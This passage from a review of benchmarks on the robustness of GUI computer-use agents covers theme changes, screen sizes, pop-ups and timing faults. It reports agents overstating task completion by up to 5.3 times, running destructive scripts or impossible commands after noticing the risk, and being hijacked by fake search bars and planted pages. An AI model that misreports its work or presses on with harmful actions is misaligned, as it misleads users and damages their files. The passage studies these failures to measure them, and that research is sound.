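| Misleading descriptions | 79 | 75 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
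| Adversarial descriptions | 81 | 75 | 23 | 2 | 10 |

The paper's most prominent result is that the success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranges from 4% to 63% depending on the version, counting only tasks that it solved on at least one version. Over all tasks, the range is 2% to 29%, which is still a large difference. For Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS, the overall deviation was more than twice the deviation within a version.

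No variation was bad for every model. With German text, Kimi-VL failed almost every time, UI-TARS did as well as in English, and Claude Sonnet 4 did better. Qwen2.5-VL improved with misleading descriptions, partly because of one task, opening a particular app's page, where its success rate rose from 6% on the default version to 100% with the misleading text. Developers therefore cannot expect a list of "hard" themes based on one model's results to apply to another.

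GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had fairly steady averages, but their results on individual tasks varied more. GPT-4o forwarded a message correctly in 43% of attempts with the script typeface, 7% on the default version and 0% with any of the four text changes. Claude Sonnet 4 ranged from 20% with the dark theme to 100% with long descriptions in the detailed results, though the paper's main text gives 75% as the upper end. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 5 to 14 attempts per version, so luck probably explains part of the variation. The default version was among the worst for both models, so performance on the original design was not an upper limit.

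The dark theme's effect on UI-TARS looks like the clearest case of damage from appearance alone. The model removed a saved place from the map in 93% of attempts on the default version and in none with the dark theme. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that lower contrast could be the reason, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect varied with screen size while the colours stayed the same. In their separate test of screen sizes, UI-TARS completed 69% of tasks with the default theme and 6% with the dark one at 1920 by 1080 pixels. At 1280 by 720 pixels, the figures were 63% and 61%, so testing only on the smaller screen would have missed the problem.

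Long descriptions also halved the success rate of UI-TARS, although the apps' buttons and rules stayed the same. Longer text may push controls off the bottom of the screen, so an agent that sees only screenshots has to scroll to find them. If so, a change in content can add steps to a task even when nobody has redesigned the workflow.

Ullrich and colleagues also counted loops, in which an agent repeats the same action or short sequence of actions. Unsuccessful runs had 1.5 loops on average and successful runs 0.2. UI-TARS averaged 2.2 loops with the dark theme and 1.2 with the default. It also went to an app unrelated to the task in 50% of runs with the dark theme, compared with 5% with the default. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rate of such detours rose from 3% to 45% when the pages contained adversarial descriptions.

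The counts of invalid actions are harder to interpret. An action is invalid if its format is wrong, if it does not exist in the test environment or if it refers to something that is not there. GPT-4o produced none on the default version and 0.07 per run with adversarial descriptions, such as a banner stating that the task was complete. UI-TARS produced between 0.7 and 2.6 per run, but these may reflect a mismatch with the test harness more than errors in reading the screen. Its most common invalid actions included "finished" and "wait", which look like commands from its own training format that the harness did not accept. It made the fewest invalid actions with the dark theme, where it succeeded least, perhaps because it rarely got far enough to declare the task finished.

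Some of the eight variations, such as a script typeface throughout, are rare in real applications. The team also ran a smaller test with three popular typefaces, three popular colour palettes and several common languages, in which agents added items to the to-do list. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree succeeded every time. UI-TARS did too, except with the typeface Roboto, where it succeeded 33% of the time. GPT-4o without the tree failed every time. Everyday differences in style therefore caused little trouble for the agents that could do this very easy task.

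### Redesigns that change the steps

Real redesigns usually change more than colours and typefaces. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) rebuilds an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions each. Five versions follow web design from about 2000 to 2025 and are modelled on archived pages, and the sixth is a minimal design for comparison. The articles and products are the same in every version. There are 231 goals, which gives 1,386 combinations of goal and version. One goal is to find how many sound bars cost less than 150 dollars, and another is to place an order and report the confirmation code. Fixed rules check the answers to all but two of the goals.

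The versions differ in the steps they require as well as in appearance. In the oldest encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and finds an article only if the agent types its exact title, while later versions suggest titles as the agent types. On the 2024 news site, the agent must click a magnifying-glass icon before a search box appears. The three oldest shops put product details on separate pages, while the 2015 and 2025 shops put them in tabs on one page. The 2025 shop also shows pop-up advertisements.

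Ishmam and Marino tested small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives success rates in percent, before any extra training, for two models that accept both text and images. Marked screenshots have a label on each control. The gaps are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model and input | All versions | Worst version | Best version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 24.3 | 20.4 | 27.8 | 7.4 |
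| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 23.0 | 19.4 | 27.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, marked screenshots | 11.9 | 2.6 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, plain screenshots | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B, HTML | 15.3 | 12.6 | 19.7 | 7.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B, accessibility tree | 18.3 | 15.2 | 21.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B, marked screenshots | 11.0 | 7.4 | 14.8 | 7.4 |
| Gemma-3 12B, plain screenshots | 8.8 | 8.1 | 10.7 | 2.6 |

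The same Qwen model had a gap of 18.8 points with marked screenshots and about 8 points with text. Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents relying on images are more vulnerable to redesigns, probably because the look of a page changes more than its code does. The Qwen results support their conclusion, since the model's weights were identical in both conditions. A variant that reasons at length before acting showed the same pattern, with gaps of 11.0 points with marked screenshots and 4.8 to 7.1 points with text.

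Gemma's results give much less support. Its gap with marked screenshots was about the same as with HTML, and its gap with plain screenshots was the smallest of all its inputs. That is partly because a model with a success rate of 8.8% cannot drop much. But the gap was also smaller than with HTML in relative terms: Gemma's worst score was 76% of its best with plain screenshots and 64% with HTML. Qwen's tiny gap with plain screenshots means nothing, because the model failed almost everywhere.

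The tasks also favour text. Ishmam and Marino classify the rendered page as necessary or helpful for only 59 of the 231 goals, such as naming the colour of a product. An agent can reach the other 172 from the text alone.

Luck may explain much of the smaller gaps. Each version's score comes from three attempts at each of 103 goals. If every attempt had the same 25% chance of success, six identical versions would show an average gap of about 6 points. The real effect of luck is probably smaller, because an agent always solves some goals and never solves others. Still, the gaps of 7 or 8 points with text input are only weak evidence that the redesigns had any effect. Luck cannot plausibly produce a gap of 18.8 points.

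The study's flip rate, the share of goals that an agent solves on at least one version and fails on at least one other, has the same weakness. The rate was 75% for Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, with the accessibility tree. Ishmam and Marino attribute each flip to the version because they reason that a goal the agent can reach on one version should be reachable on all. But an agent with a one-in-five chance of solving each goal by luck would have a flip rate of about 74% after one attempt on each of six identical copies of a site. Without a comparable figure for repeated attempts on one version, it's impossible to tell how many flips the redesigns caused. GUI-Perturbed also lacked this baseline.

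The human success rate was 97.1% on all six versions, which is good evidence that the old designs remain usable. The scores are identical partly because participants first tried each task on one randomly chosen version, then repeated only the tasks they had failed and some of the harder ones on all six.

### Looks or steps

In OpenApps, a dark theme changes only the colours, so a lower success rate must come from the change in appearance. A new version in TimeWarp also changes positions, page structure and sometimes the route to the answer, so the success rate reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

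With marked screenshots, all three models that accept images scored lowest on one of the two oldest versions, which have simple code but a cluttered or unfamiliar look. With text input, Qwen-3 VL did worst on the fifth version, from the 2020s, which has more complicated code, pop-ups and hidden search boxes. These results fit the idea that an unfamiliar look mainly affects agents that work from images, while extra steps affect agents that work from text or images.

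In the shop, it is hard to separate the effect of a page's appearance from the effect of the steps it requires. Averaged over the three models, success with marked screenshots was below 3% on the 2000 version and about 20% on the 2015 version. Crowding is unlikely to be the reason, because the pages have almost the same number of controls, 24 and 25 on average. The improvement could come from the product images, which take up 1% of the visible area in the earlier version and 20% in the later one, from the agent no longer having to open separate pages for product details, or from both.

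To separate the effect of a new look from the effect of new steps, an experimenter would need four versions of the same site, one for each combination of old or new look and old or new steps. In the calendar, the experimenter would change the theme and move "New event" into a menu, first separately and then together. If the agent's success rate fell only when the button moved, practice with different themes would not help it. If making both changes lowered the success rate by far more than the sum of the separate losses, testing each change alone would underestimate the risk of a real redesign. Ullrich and colleagues tested a few combinations of themes and languages, but none that changed the steps.

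The remedy depends on why the agent failed. An agent that cannot recognise a button in a new theme may need better image training or the accessibility tree. More precise clicking would not help an agent that types into a search box before it has opened, because the agent has to notice that nothing happened and work out the missing step.

### The same app on another person's phone

Two people with the same version of an app see different screens because the app shows each person's own posts, songs and messages. In October 2026, Park, Shim and Gong's *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* tested how this affects agents. The researchers filled ten simulated phone apps, including Reddit, Spotify and WeChat, with content for ten invented users. A program compared each user's interests with the available content and put the closest matches into lists, most of which had 20 items. The apps' structure and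 controls stayed the same.

Every user had 120 tasks. In half of them, the target was an item that appeared for all users, and in the other half it came from that user's own content. The instruction either named the target or described it indirectly, for example as "a gardening post seeking flower ideas". Six open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters attempted all the tasks from screenshots.

The models completed 50.0% of the tasks on average, and the rate for individual users ranged from 43.8% to 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst user was 6.9 points for common targets and 13.6 points for personal ones. Common targets allow a cleaner comparison because the request and the target are the same for everyone, but the gap for them is too small to be convincing. Each user's rate for common targets comes from 360 attempts, so ten users with identical phones could differ by as much as 8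 points by chance. The larger gap for personal targets is less likely to be chance, but those targets differ between users, and some users may have had items that were harder to find.

Park and colleagues also measure the share of tasks that a model completed for all ten users. This share was between 17% and 26%, while the models' ordinary success rates were between 47% and 54%. A company that offers an agent to many customers would care about the lower figure. Personal content may not have caused the difference, because a model that occasionally fails at random can also fail for at least one of the ten users.

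The researchers then divided each task into subgoals, such as opening a page or choosing an item, to see where the models failed. Success was about 12 points lower on screens whose content depended on the user than on screens that were the same for everyone, and all six models showed a drop. Part of this gap is probably due to the type of step. Screens with personal content tend to require choosing one item from a long list, which would be harder than using the fixed navigation controls on shared screens even if every user had the same list. On screens with personal content, the models did even worse when the target was itself a personal item.

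The mistakes followed two patterns. Sometimes the model opened a similar item before the target had appeared, instead of scrolling further. At other times the target was already visible, but the model chose a neighbouring item. Both happened even when the instruction gave the target's exact name. The wording of the instruction mattered more than the user. Models completed 59.3% of tasks when the instruction named the target and 40.7% when it described the target indirectly. This agrees with the grounding tests, where changing the wording hurt performance more than changing the page.

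Personal content is common enough that these errors matter. Park and colleagues also analysed recordings from 83 real phone users in 102 apps. About 86% of the screen segments (consecutive steps on one screen) contained some text that appeared for only one user of the app. The six models were about 5 percentage points less likely to predict every action in a segment correctly when it contained such text. The recordings can't show whether the personal text caused this gap, because the tasks and apps also differed between the two groups of segments.

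### The same page on a larger screen

A new monitor can change an interface even when the developer hasn't changed the software. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) tested five agents on 226 tasks at three screen sizes. The 136 simple tasks use a single kind of control, such as a date picker or a menu, and the 90 complex ones involve copying data between documents or using imitations of business software. The researchers work for UiPath, which sells automation software, and three of the agents are versions of UiPath's product with different language models. The table gives success rates in percent.

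| Agent | Simple, 1024×768 | Simple, 1920×1080 | Simple, 4K | Complex, 1024×768 | Complex, 1920×1080 | Complex, 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 89.0 | 73.5 | 37.5 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 91.2 | 84.6 | 35.3 | 11.9 | 16.4 | 3.0 |
| UiPath with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.6 | 82.4 | 39.0 | 10.5 | 13.4 | 11.9 |
| UiPath with GPT-5 mini | 90.4 | 89.0 | 51.5 | 13.4 | 26.9 | 14.9 |
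| UiPath with GPT-5 | 94.1 | 91.2 | 69.1 | 17.9 | 28.4 | 11.9 |

On simple tasks, every agent did worse as the screen grew. Between the smallest and largest screens, the loss ranged from 25 points for UiPath's agent with GPT-5 to 56 points for OpenAI's agent. These are among the largest effects of any interface change in this section, and users change this setting without thinking about it. The 10 to 20% variation across screen sizes given in the paper's text understates these results.

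Cristescu and colleagues report that the agents predicted the wrong position more often on larger screens. One likely reason is that screenshots are shrunk before the model processes them, which leaves controls on a 4K screen very small. The benchmark does not test whether this or an error in converting coordinates caused the wrong predictions.

On complex tasks, by contrast, four of the five agents did better at 1920 by 1080 than on the smallest screen, presumably because they could see more of a table or form without scrolling. In Ullrich and colleagues' test, UI-TARS also completed more tasks with the default theme as the screen grew from 480 by 320 pixels to 1920 by 1080. There seems to be a middle range in which an agent can see enough of the page and the controls are still large enough to hit. The best screen size depends on both the model and the task, so a success rate measured on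 one size may be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

The UiPath benchmark also includes different designs of the same control. It has 20 date pickers, for instance, with pop-up calendars, typed dates and time zones. But each design comes with its own task, so a failure could be due to the design or the task.

### Stronger agents and newer models

Most of the evidence that agents are not generally fragile comes from the stronger ones. In OpenApps, GPT-4o averaged between 78% and 84% on all eight variations, and Claude Sonnet 4 between 69% and 82%. GPT-4o's differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. UiPath's agent with GPT-5 had both the highest success rate on simple tasks and the smallest loss on a 4K screen.

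The strong agents had advantages besides more capable models, so their reliability can't be attributed to capability alone. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 received the accessibility tree, which contains the same controls under any theme. When Ullrich and colleagues took the tree away from GPT-4o in a smaller test, its success rate fell from 100% to 11%, with little difference between variations. Its reliability under new themes therefore depended heavily on the tree. UiPath's product uses separate models to find controls on the screen.

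Models with similar success rates can differ in reliability. With marked screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B and Gemma-3 12B completed 11.9% and 11.0% of the tasks in TimeWarp, but their success rates differed between versions by 18.8 and 7.4 points, respectively.

GPT-5 succeeded in 757 of 768 runs across the six versions when Ishmam and Marino used it to produce recordings for training other models. It worked from the accessibility tree and was given the expected answer to each goal and a plan that a person had corrected. The result is therefore not a fair measure of what GPT-5 can do alone. Without the human corrections, its success rate was 60 to 70% on a subset of the tasks. The result does show that a capable agent with a sound plan can operate all of these interfaces. The people who corrected the plans had used only one version of each site, so the plans did not contain instructions for particular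 layouts, and GPT-5 had to find the search box or open the menu by itself.

None of these four studies includes a leading commercial model released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are much stronger than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the fifteen short tasks in OpenApps may be so easy for them that their success rates would barely differ between versions of the apps. The loss on large screens is probably also smaller now, because the newest models are much better at finding small controls in high-resolution screenshots. That improvement gives less reason to expect progress on redesigns that change the steps of a task, because the agent then has to find a new way to reach the same result.

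## Interruptions, delays and misleading controls

Reminders, slow connections and other programs can change the screen between an agent's actions, whereas a redesigned page usually stays the same while the agent works on it. The standard desktop test, OSWorld, does not reveal this problem because, according to *ENVS* (2026), it assumes that the agent is the only active process on the computer.

### How a correct decision becomes a wrong click

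An agent always acts on old information, and Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured how old. On ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, an average of 6.51 seconds passed between the screenshot and the mouse or keyboard action based on it, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. That is long enough for the calendar to change:

1. At 0 seconds, the harness takes a screenshot. "Save" is at (900, 600), and a "Clear form" button is 60 pixels above it.
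2. The model spends the next six seconds on its reply. It correctly decides to press "Save" and returns the button's position.
3. At 4 seconds, a late-loading notice 60 pixels high appears at the top of the page and pushes everything else down.
4. At 6.5 seconds, the harness clicks at (900, 600), where "Clear form" is now, and the form loses its contents.

The plan and the grounding were both right for the screenshot. In the notation of *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), $t_c$ is the time of the screenshot, $t_u$ is the time of the action, and $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ is the element or value that action $a$ refers to in state $s$. The subscripts are clock times, not steps. The fault occurs when

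$$\mathrm{Bind}(a, s_{t_c}) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_{t_u}).$$

In the example, the left side is "Save" and the right side is "Clear form".

A dialog can cause the same fault without moving anything. If a reminder opens over "Save" at 4 seconds, the click may land on the reminder's "Snooze" button. If a chat window comes to the front and takes keyboard focus, the agent may type "Dentist" into a conversation and press Enter. Clicking on a reference from the accessibility tree helps when a button has moved, but it doesn't stop another window from taking focus.

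The risk grows with the length of a task. If the screen changes at random once every five minutes on average, the chance of at least one change during a gap of $\Delta$ seconds between screenshot and action is $1 - e^{-\Delta/300}$. This is about 2% for a gap of 6.51 seconds, and 48% over 30 such actions. Most of these changes would not affect the target, so the failure rate would be much lower, but a test with only a few clicks would rarely reveal the problem. Longer written reasoning improves grounding in some models, but it also widens the gap. Sending several actions in one reply widens it too, because the screenshot is older by the time the last action runs.

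### Events that no screenshot shows

A change can also disappear before the next screenshot. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, built 149 desktop tasks around such events. In one, a login page briefly shows a cache-error message telling the user to click "Refresh". An agent that misses the message keeps clicking "Login". The best of seven models, Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 15.1% of the tasks, and OpenAI's o3 completed 8.7%.

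The team then recorded the screen as video, gave Qwen3-VL-8B the most informative frames and had GPT-5.4-mini review its progress. This raised the success rate to 22.1%, but only part of the gain came from the video, since selecting frames without the reviewer gave 17.4%. When Qwen3-VL-8B reviewed its own progress, the rate fell to 11.3%, below that of the plain model. Liu and colleagues did not run the same tasks without the brief events, so their results don't measure how much the events lowered the success rate.

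### Forty-two disturbances and seven agents

*RealGUINoise* compares agents' performance with and without disturbances on 207 tasks, 172 on websites and 35 in Android apps. The researchers inserted disturbances into the code of saved copies of real sites, including Google, Amazon and the BBC, and built disturbed versions of open-source phone apps. The 42 disturbances include cookie banners, incoming calls, tiny close buttons and fake search bars.

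Seven agent frameworks attempted the tasks. A framework is the software around the model, including the harness, the instructions and the method of describing the screen. Six frameworks used GPT-5.5, and the seventh, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, used Claude Opus 4.8. These models are newer than those in the other robustness tests described here, but older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Each framework attempted each task three times without disturbances and three times with them, with at most ten steps per attempt. A task counted as completed if at least one of the three attempts succeeded, a measure called pass@3.

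Let $p_c$ be the share of tasks completed without disturbances and $p_n$ the share completed with them. The relative degradation is

$$\frac{p_c - p_n}{p_c}.$$

The task completion rate of Self-Operating Computer, a framework that controls the desktop from screenshots, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, a relative degradation of $(85.6 - 71.4)/85.6 \approx 16.6\%$. The rate for WebVoyager, a web agent, fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. This drop was slightly smaller in percentage points (13.4 versus 14.2), but the relative degradation was 42.9% because WebVoyager started from a much lower rate.

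Every framework did worse on disturbed screens, with relative drops ranging from 13.8% for OpenManus to 78.6% for AppAgent, a phone agent. The 78.6% figure is based on very few tasks. AppAgent completed 14 of the 35 phone tasks (40.0%) on undisturbed screens and 3 (8.6%) on disturbed ones. Mobile-Agent-E, the other phone agent, also completed 14 on undisturbed screens but completed 9 on disturbed ones.

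| Category | What the disturbance affects | Relative degradation | Action difference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | When information appears, including delays and interruptions | 35.3% | 1.06 |
| Logical | What the content seems to mean | 26.7% | 0.96 |
| Behavioural | How the interface responds to actions | 23.1% | 0.80 |
| Visual | How elements look and whether they are visible | 16.0% | 1.15 |

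Temporal disturbances did the most harm and visual ones the least, but the categories are broad. The temporal category includes an incoming call that fills the phone's screen, and the visual category includes cookie banners and videos that cover the page, as well as font changes. Individual disturbances ranged from washed-out colours, which had almost no effect, to incoming calls, phone notifications and a web page embedded inside another, each of which caused every task to fail.

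The action difference rate measures how far a disturbance changes the agent's route. A step consists of the screen before an action, the action and the screen after it. If the undisturbed attempt has $N_{\text{clean}}$ steps, and the disturbed attempt replaces $S$ of them, leaves out $D$ and adds $I$ new ones, then

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{S + D + I}{N_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Suppose a task takes four steps without disturbances. An agent that needs five extra steps to close a banner and find its way back, then completes the task, has a rate of $5/4 = 1.25$. An agent that gives up after the first step leaves out three steps and has a lower rate of $3/4 = 0.75$.

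Self-Operating Computer had the highest rate (1.34) and completed the most tasks under disturbance, while AppAgent had the lowest rate (0.79) and completed the fewest. Even when an agent succeeded both with and without the disturbance, the rate averaged 0.81. However, two undisturbed attempts by the same agent would also differ, and the study doesn't report by how much.

The ten-step limit probably makes the disturbances look more harmful than they are. Closing a banner uses up a step, and in one shopping task the agent had already returned to the right search when it reached the limit. Another weakness is that GPT-5.5 judged whether each attempt had succeeded, including attempts by the six frameworks that ran on GPT-5.5. In a pilot study, it agreed with people on 94.4% of decisions about completion and 97.2% of those about safety. Those percentages would be consistent with a sample of only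 36 attempts, with agreement on 34 and 35 of them respectively.

### Do some agent designs cope better?

The frameworks differ in what they give the model and how the model selects a target. The table shows how much each framework's performance dropped under visual disturbances.

| Framework | What the model receives | How it selects a target | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Messages and tool output | Tool calls | 6.2% |
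| Claude Computer Use | Screenshot | Coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Screenshot | Coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E | Screenshot with recognised text and icons | Coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Marked screenshot and element text | Element | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Screenshot and page structure | Element | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Labelled screenshot and element list | Element | 62.5% |

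Frameworks that click on coordinates lost less performance than those that choose an element from a list. This seems to conflict with the TimeWarp experiment, in which Qwen-3 VL was more stable across redesigns when it worked from text. One possible reason is that the disturbances are part of the page's code, so a fake search bar can appear in the list of elements as well as on the screen. The researchers suggest that a structured description of the page helps only while it matches what is visible.

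The comparison can't establish that coordinates are better, because the frameworks also differ in their instructions, planning, memory and way of carrying out actions, and Claude Computer Use has a different model. The team therefore calls the pattern exploratory. The phone results are also based on very few tasks. Each phone agent completed only 14 tasks without disturbances, so 12.5% and 62.5% probably mean that one agent lost one task out of eight and the other lost five.

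### Pop-ups, accidental clicks and an onlooker

In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied nine disturbances, one at a time, to the 369 OSWorld tasks. They also built a remedy on top of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the strongest of the nine models they tested. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Disturbance | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | With the remedy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 27.8 | 3.6 |
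| Pop-ups | 10.3 | 21.5 | 11.2 |
| Login check | 10.5 | 20.2 | 9.7 |
| Changed screen resolution | 11.7 | 12.5 | 0.8 |
| Overlapping applications | 19.3 | 21.2 | 1.9 |
| Minimised window | 20.8 | 24.5 | 3.7 |
| Lost network connection | 22.0 | 23.1 | 1.1 |
| Accidental click | 22.5 | 24.4 | 1.8 |
| Subtitles on the screen | 22.8 | 26.5 | 3.7 |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3 | 27.3 | 4.0 |

Pop-ups, login checks and resolution changes cut the model's success rate by more than half, while subtitles and stray marks had little effect. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed less than 6% of the tasks even without disturbances, so little can be learned about robustness from their results.

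In the recorded attempts, UI-TARS sometimes clicked on a pop-up that did not cover its target. When an accidental click opened a menu, it worked on the menu instead of returning to the task. When something else closed a window, it acted as if its own last action had done so. It also kept trying to use websites when there was no network connection.

The remedy has two parts. One is reinforcement learning on attempts made under different disturbances. The model makes four attempts at a task, and each earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure, with a penalty for a badly formatted answer. Training then uses the advantage

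$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. If one attempt succeeds, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58, so training makes the successful actions more likely. If all four fail, there is nothing to learn from, so the program replaces one of them with an earlier success when it has one.

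The other part is an "onlooker", the same trained model with different instructions. It describes each change on the screen, including those the agent did not cause, and adds the description to the agent's history. It also checks the starting screen and requests a restart if it finds an error.

Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 4.15 points, but this average includes undisturbed tasks, which improved by 3.6 points, so much of the improvement is a general increase in ability. Only the results for pop-ups and login checks improved by clearly more than 3.6 points. The login-check result is harder to interpret, because a restart can remove the obstacle the agent was supposed to handle. The team also drew its 128 training tasks from AgentHijack, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with it. They did not test the remedy on any of the much stronger models released in 2026.

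### After the dialog closes

An agent that dismisses a dialog may still fail to resume its task. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *D-GARA* with 152 tasks in eight Android apps, including Amazon, Facebook and Google Maps. When certain words appeared on the screen, a program interrupted the agent with a battery warning, a network problem, a permission request, an update prompt or a crash. In the main experiment, the agents took the positions of controls from the app's layout data, so few failures should be due to misjudging where a control was.

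The table shows success rates in percent. The last two columns, calculated from the published percentages, give the number of tasks that each model completed only without the interruption and only with it.

| Model | Without interruption | With interruption | Tasks lost | Tasks gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.3 | 68.4 | 32 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 60.5 | 35 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.1 | 46.1 | 49 | 14 |
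| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 50.7 | 39.5 | 40 | 23 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 59.9 | 27.0 | 55 | 5 |

Chen and colleagues measure robustness by taking the tasks a model completes without interruption and calculating the share it still completes when interrupted. GPT-4o's share is 66.7%, but much of the apparent loss must be ordinary variation between attempts, because GPT-4o also completed 22 tasks only when interrupted, and interruptions such as battery warnings are unlikely to have helped. By the McNemar test, GPT-4o's net loss could be due to chance ($\chi^2 = 2.5$), but AgentCPM's is too large for chance to explain ($\chi^2 = 40$).

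Agents completed more tasks when they could dismiss an update dialog. Many update prompts offer both "Install Now" and "Close", and the agents usually chose "Close" and carried on. With both buttons available, two small models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and AgentCPM, still completed 96.2% and 82.4%, respectively, of the tasks they had originally completed. When "Close" was missing and the agents had to go through the installation and then return to the task, these figures fell to 41.3% and 9.3%.

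An agent's record of its past actions can mislead it as much as an old screenshot can. In one attempt, GPT-4o typed a search term before the app crashed. It recognised the crash, reopened the app and returned to the search page, but then pressed the search button without retyping the term. Its history still listed the term as entered, although the current screenshot showed a different suggestion in the search box.

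### Controls that need a second try

Some interfaces look normal but don't respond as expected. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 149 tasks across ten websites built for the study. The models received screenshots, the page's HTML and the results of earlier actions, and could take up to 100 steps. Checkpoints are intermediate and final goals, such as reaching a page or completing a form. The models passed an average of 53.9% of them without disturbances and 43.0% with pop-ups.

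In another condition, each action had a 35% chance of having no effect. A person who repeats each failed action until it works needs $1/0.65 \approx 1.54$ tries per action on average, so a seven-step task should take about 10.8 steps. The human participants took 10.3 steps on average and passed every checkpoint. The models' average fell to 46.1%.

The largest loss came from buttons that needed a double click, where a single click only selected them. The average fell to 26.2%, and GPT-5.2 used an average of 95.7 of its 100 steps. A written notice explaining the rule raised the overall average only to 31.3%, although Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 28.9% to 39.0%. Few real websites require double clicks, so these results are better evidence of how models adapt than of how often they would fail on the web.

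Agents also overstated their success. In the worst case, they claimed to have completed 5.3 times as many tasks as they had. A user who relies on the agent's report would therefore miss many of these failures.

### Unsafe actions and signs to stop

A disturbance can also lead an agent to do something harmful. For each task in *RealGUINoise*, annotators listed unsafe actions and consequences, and the safety score is the share of attempts that avoid all of them. Claude Computer Use's score fell from 98.6% without disturbances to 78.6% with them. Scores for the other desktop and web frameworks fell less. Both phone agents' scores fell from 100%, to 80.0% for Mobile-Agent-E and 54.3% for AppAgent.

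A single unsafe action counts the same in these scores however serious, and some of the disturbances lead to a planted page with the words "You are hijacked!", which the judge counts as an unsafe consequence. The scores therefore do not mean that one in five of Claude's attempts would have caused real damage. In one task, an agent looking for a number of calories typed its query into a fake search pop-up, reached the planted page and returned no answer. On a real site, the same mistake might open an advertisement or something worse.

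Such a click may be an accident, but agents also continue when they have information that should make them stop. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, call this blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible. They wrote 90 tasks in which the context makes a harmless request harmful, the request is ambiguous, or the goal is contradictory or impossible. In one task, the agent has to run a script that tidies a folder, but it finds two scripts. Agents often run one without reading it and delete all the files. Another task is to create a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk.

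An AI judge found that, on average across nine models, agents intended to pursue the unwanted goal in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of intention (63.3%), and GPT-5's was 85.5%. The researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced this behaviour, so the rates do not apply to everyday requests. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

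An instruction to pause and reflect before each step lowered the average intention rate to 61.4% and Claude Opus 4's rate to 21.1%. However, agents sometimes identified a problem and proceeded anyway. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the huge partition was unsafe and unrealistic, then tried to create it because the user had asked for it. Under a similar instruction, o4-mini recommended safer file permissions, then typed the command for the unsafe ones.

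In these tasks, the sign to stop is in the request, a file or the state of the computer. Shayegani and colleagues did not test whether an agent also ignores a warning in a dialog that interrupts its work. The closest evidence is that UI-TARS kept trying to use websites without a network connection, but it may not have recognised the problem. An agent that mistakes a fake search bar for a real one needs better perception or a check of the screen after each action, while an agent that recognises a warning and continues needs a better rule for when to stop. The safety score in *RealGUINoise* combines both kinds of failure, so it can't show which caused Claude's 20-point fall.

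## Repeated attempts and long tasks

An agent can fail even when the interface hasn't changed. For example, it might add the dentist appointment correctly on Monday, then save it under the wrong date on Tuesday when given the same request and the same starting calendar. A model can respond differently to the same screenshot because the software running it usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model assigns. A different click leads to a different next screenshot, which makes the later steps of the two attempts differ more. The computer's behavior also varies slightly, for instance in how quickly a page loads.

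An agent's average score can stay the same across repeated attempts even when its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of an interface, GPT-5 mini attempted the same 278 tasks twice using only screenshots. Its success rate was 52.5% both times, but 48 tasks (17.3%) had a different result the second time. Some of the changed results in GUI-Perturbed and TimeWarp may also be due to this variation between attempts.

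### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If every attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k.$$

With a success rate of 70% and three attempts, pass@3 is $1 - 0.3^3 = 97.3\%$ and pass^3 is $0.7^3 = 34.3\%$. Pass@k suits a user who checks each result and can discard the bad ones. Someone who lets an agent enter appointments unattended needs a high pass^k.

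In practice $p$ is unknown, so an experimenter runs the task $n$ times, counts the successes $c$, and uses the estimates

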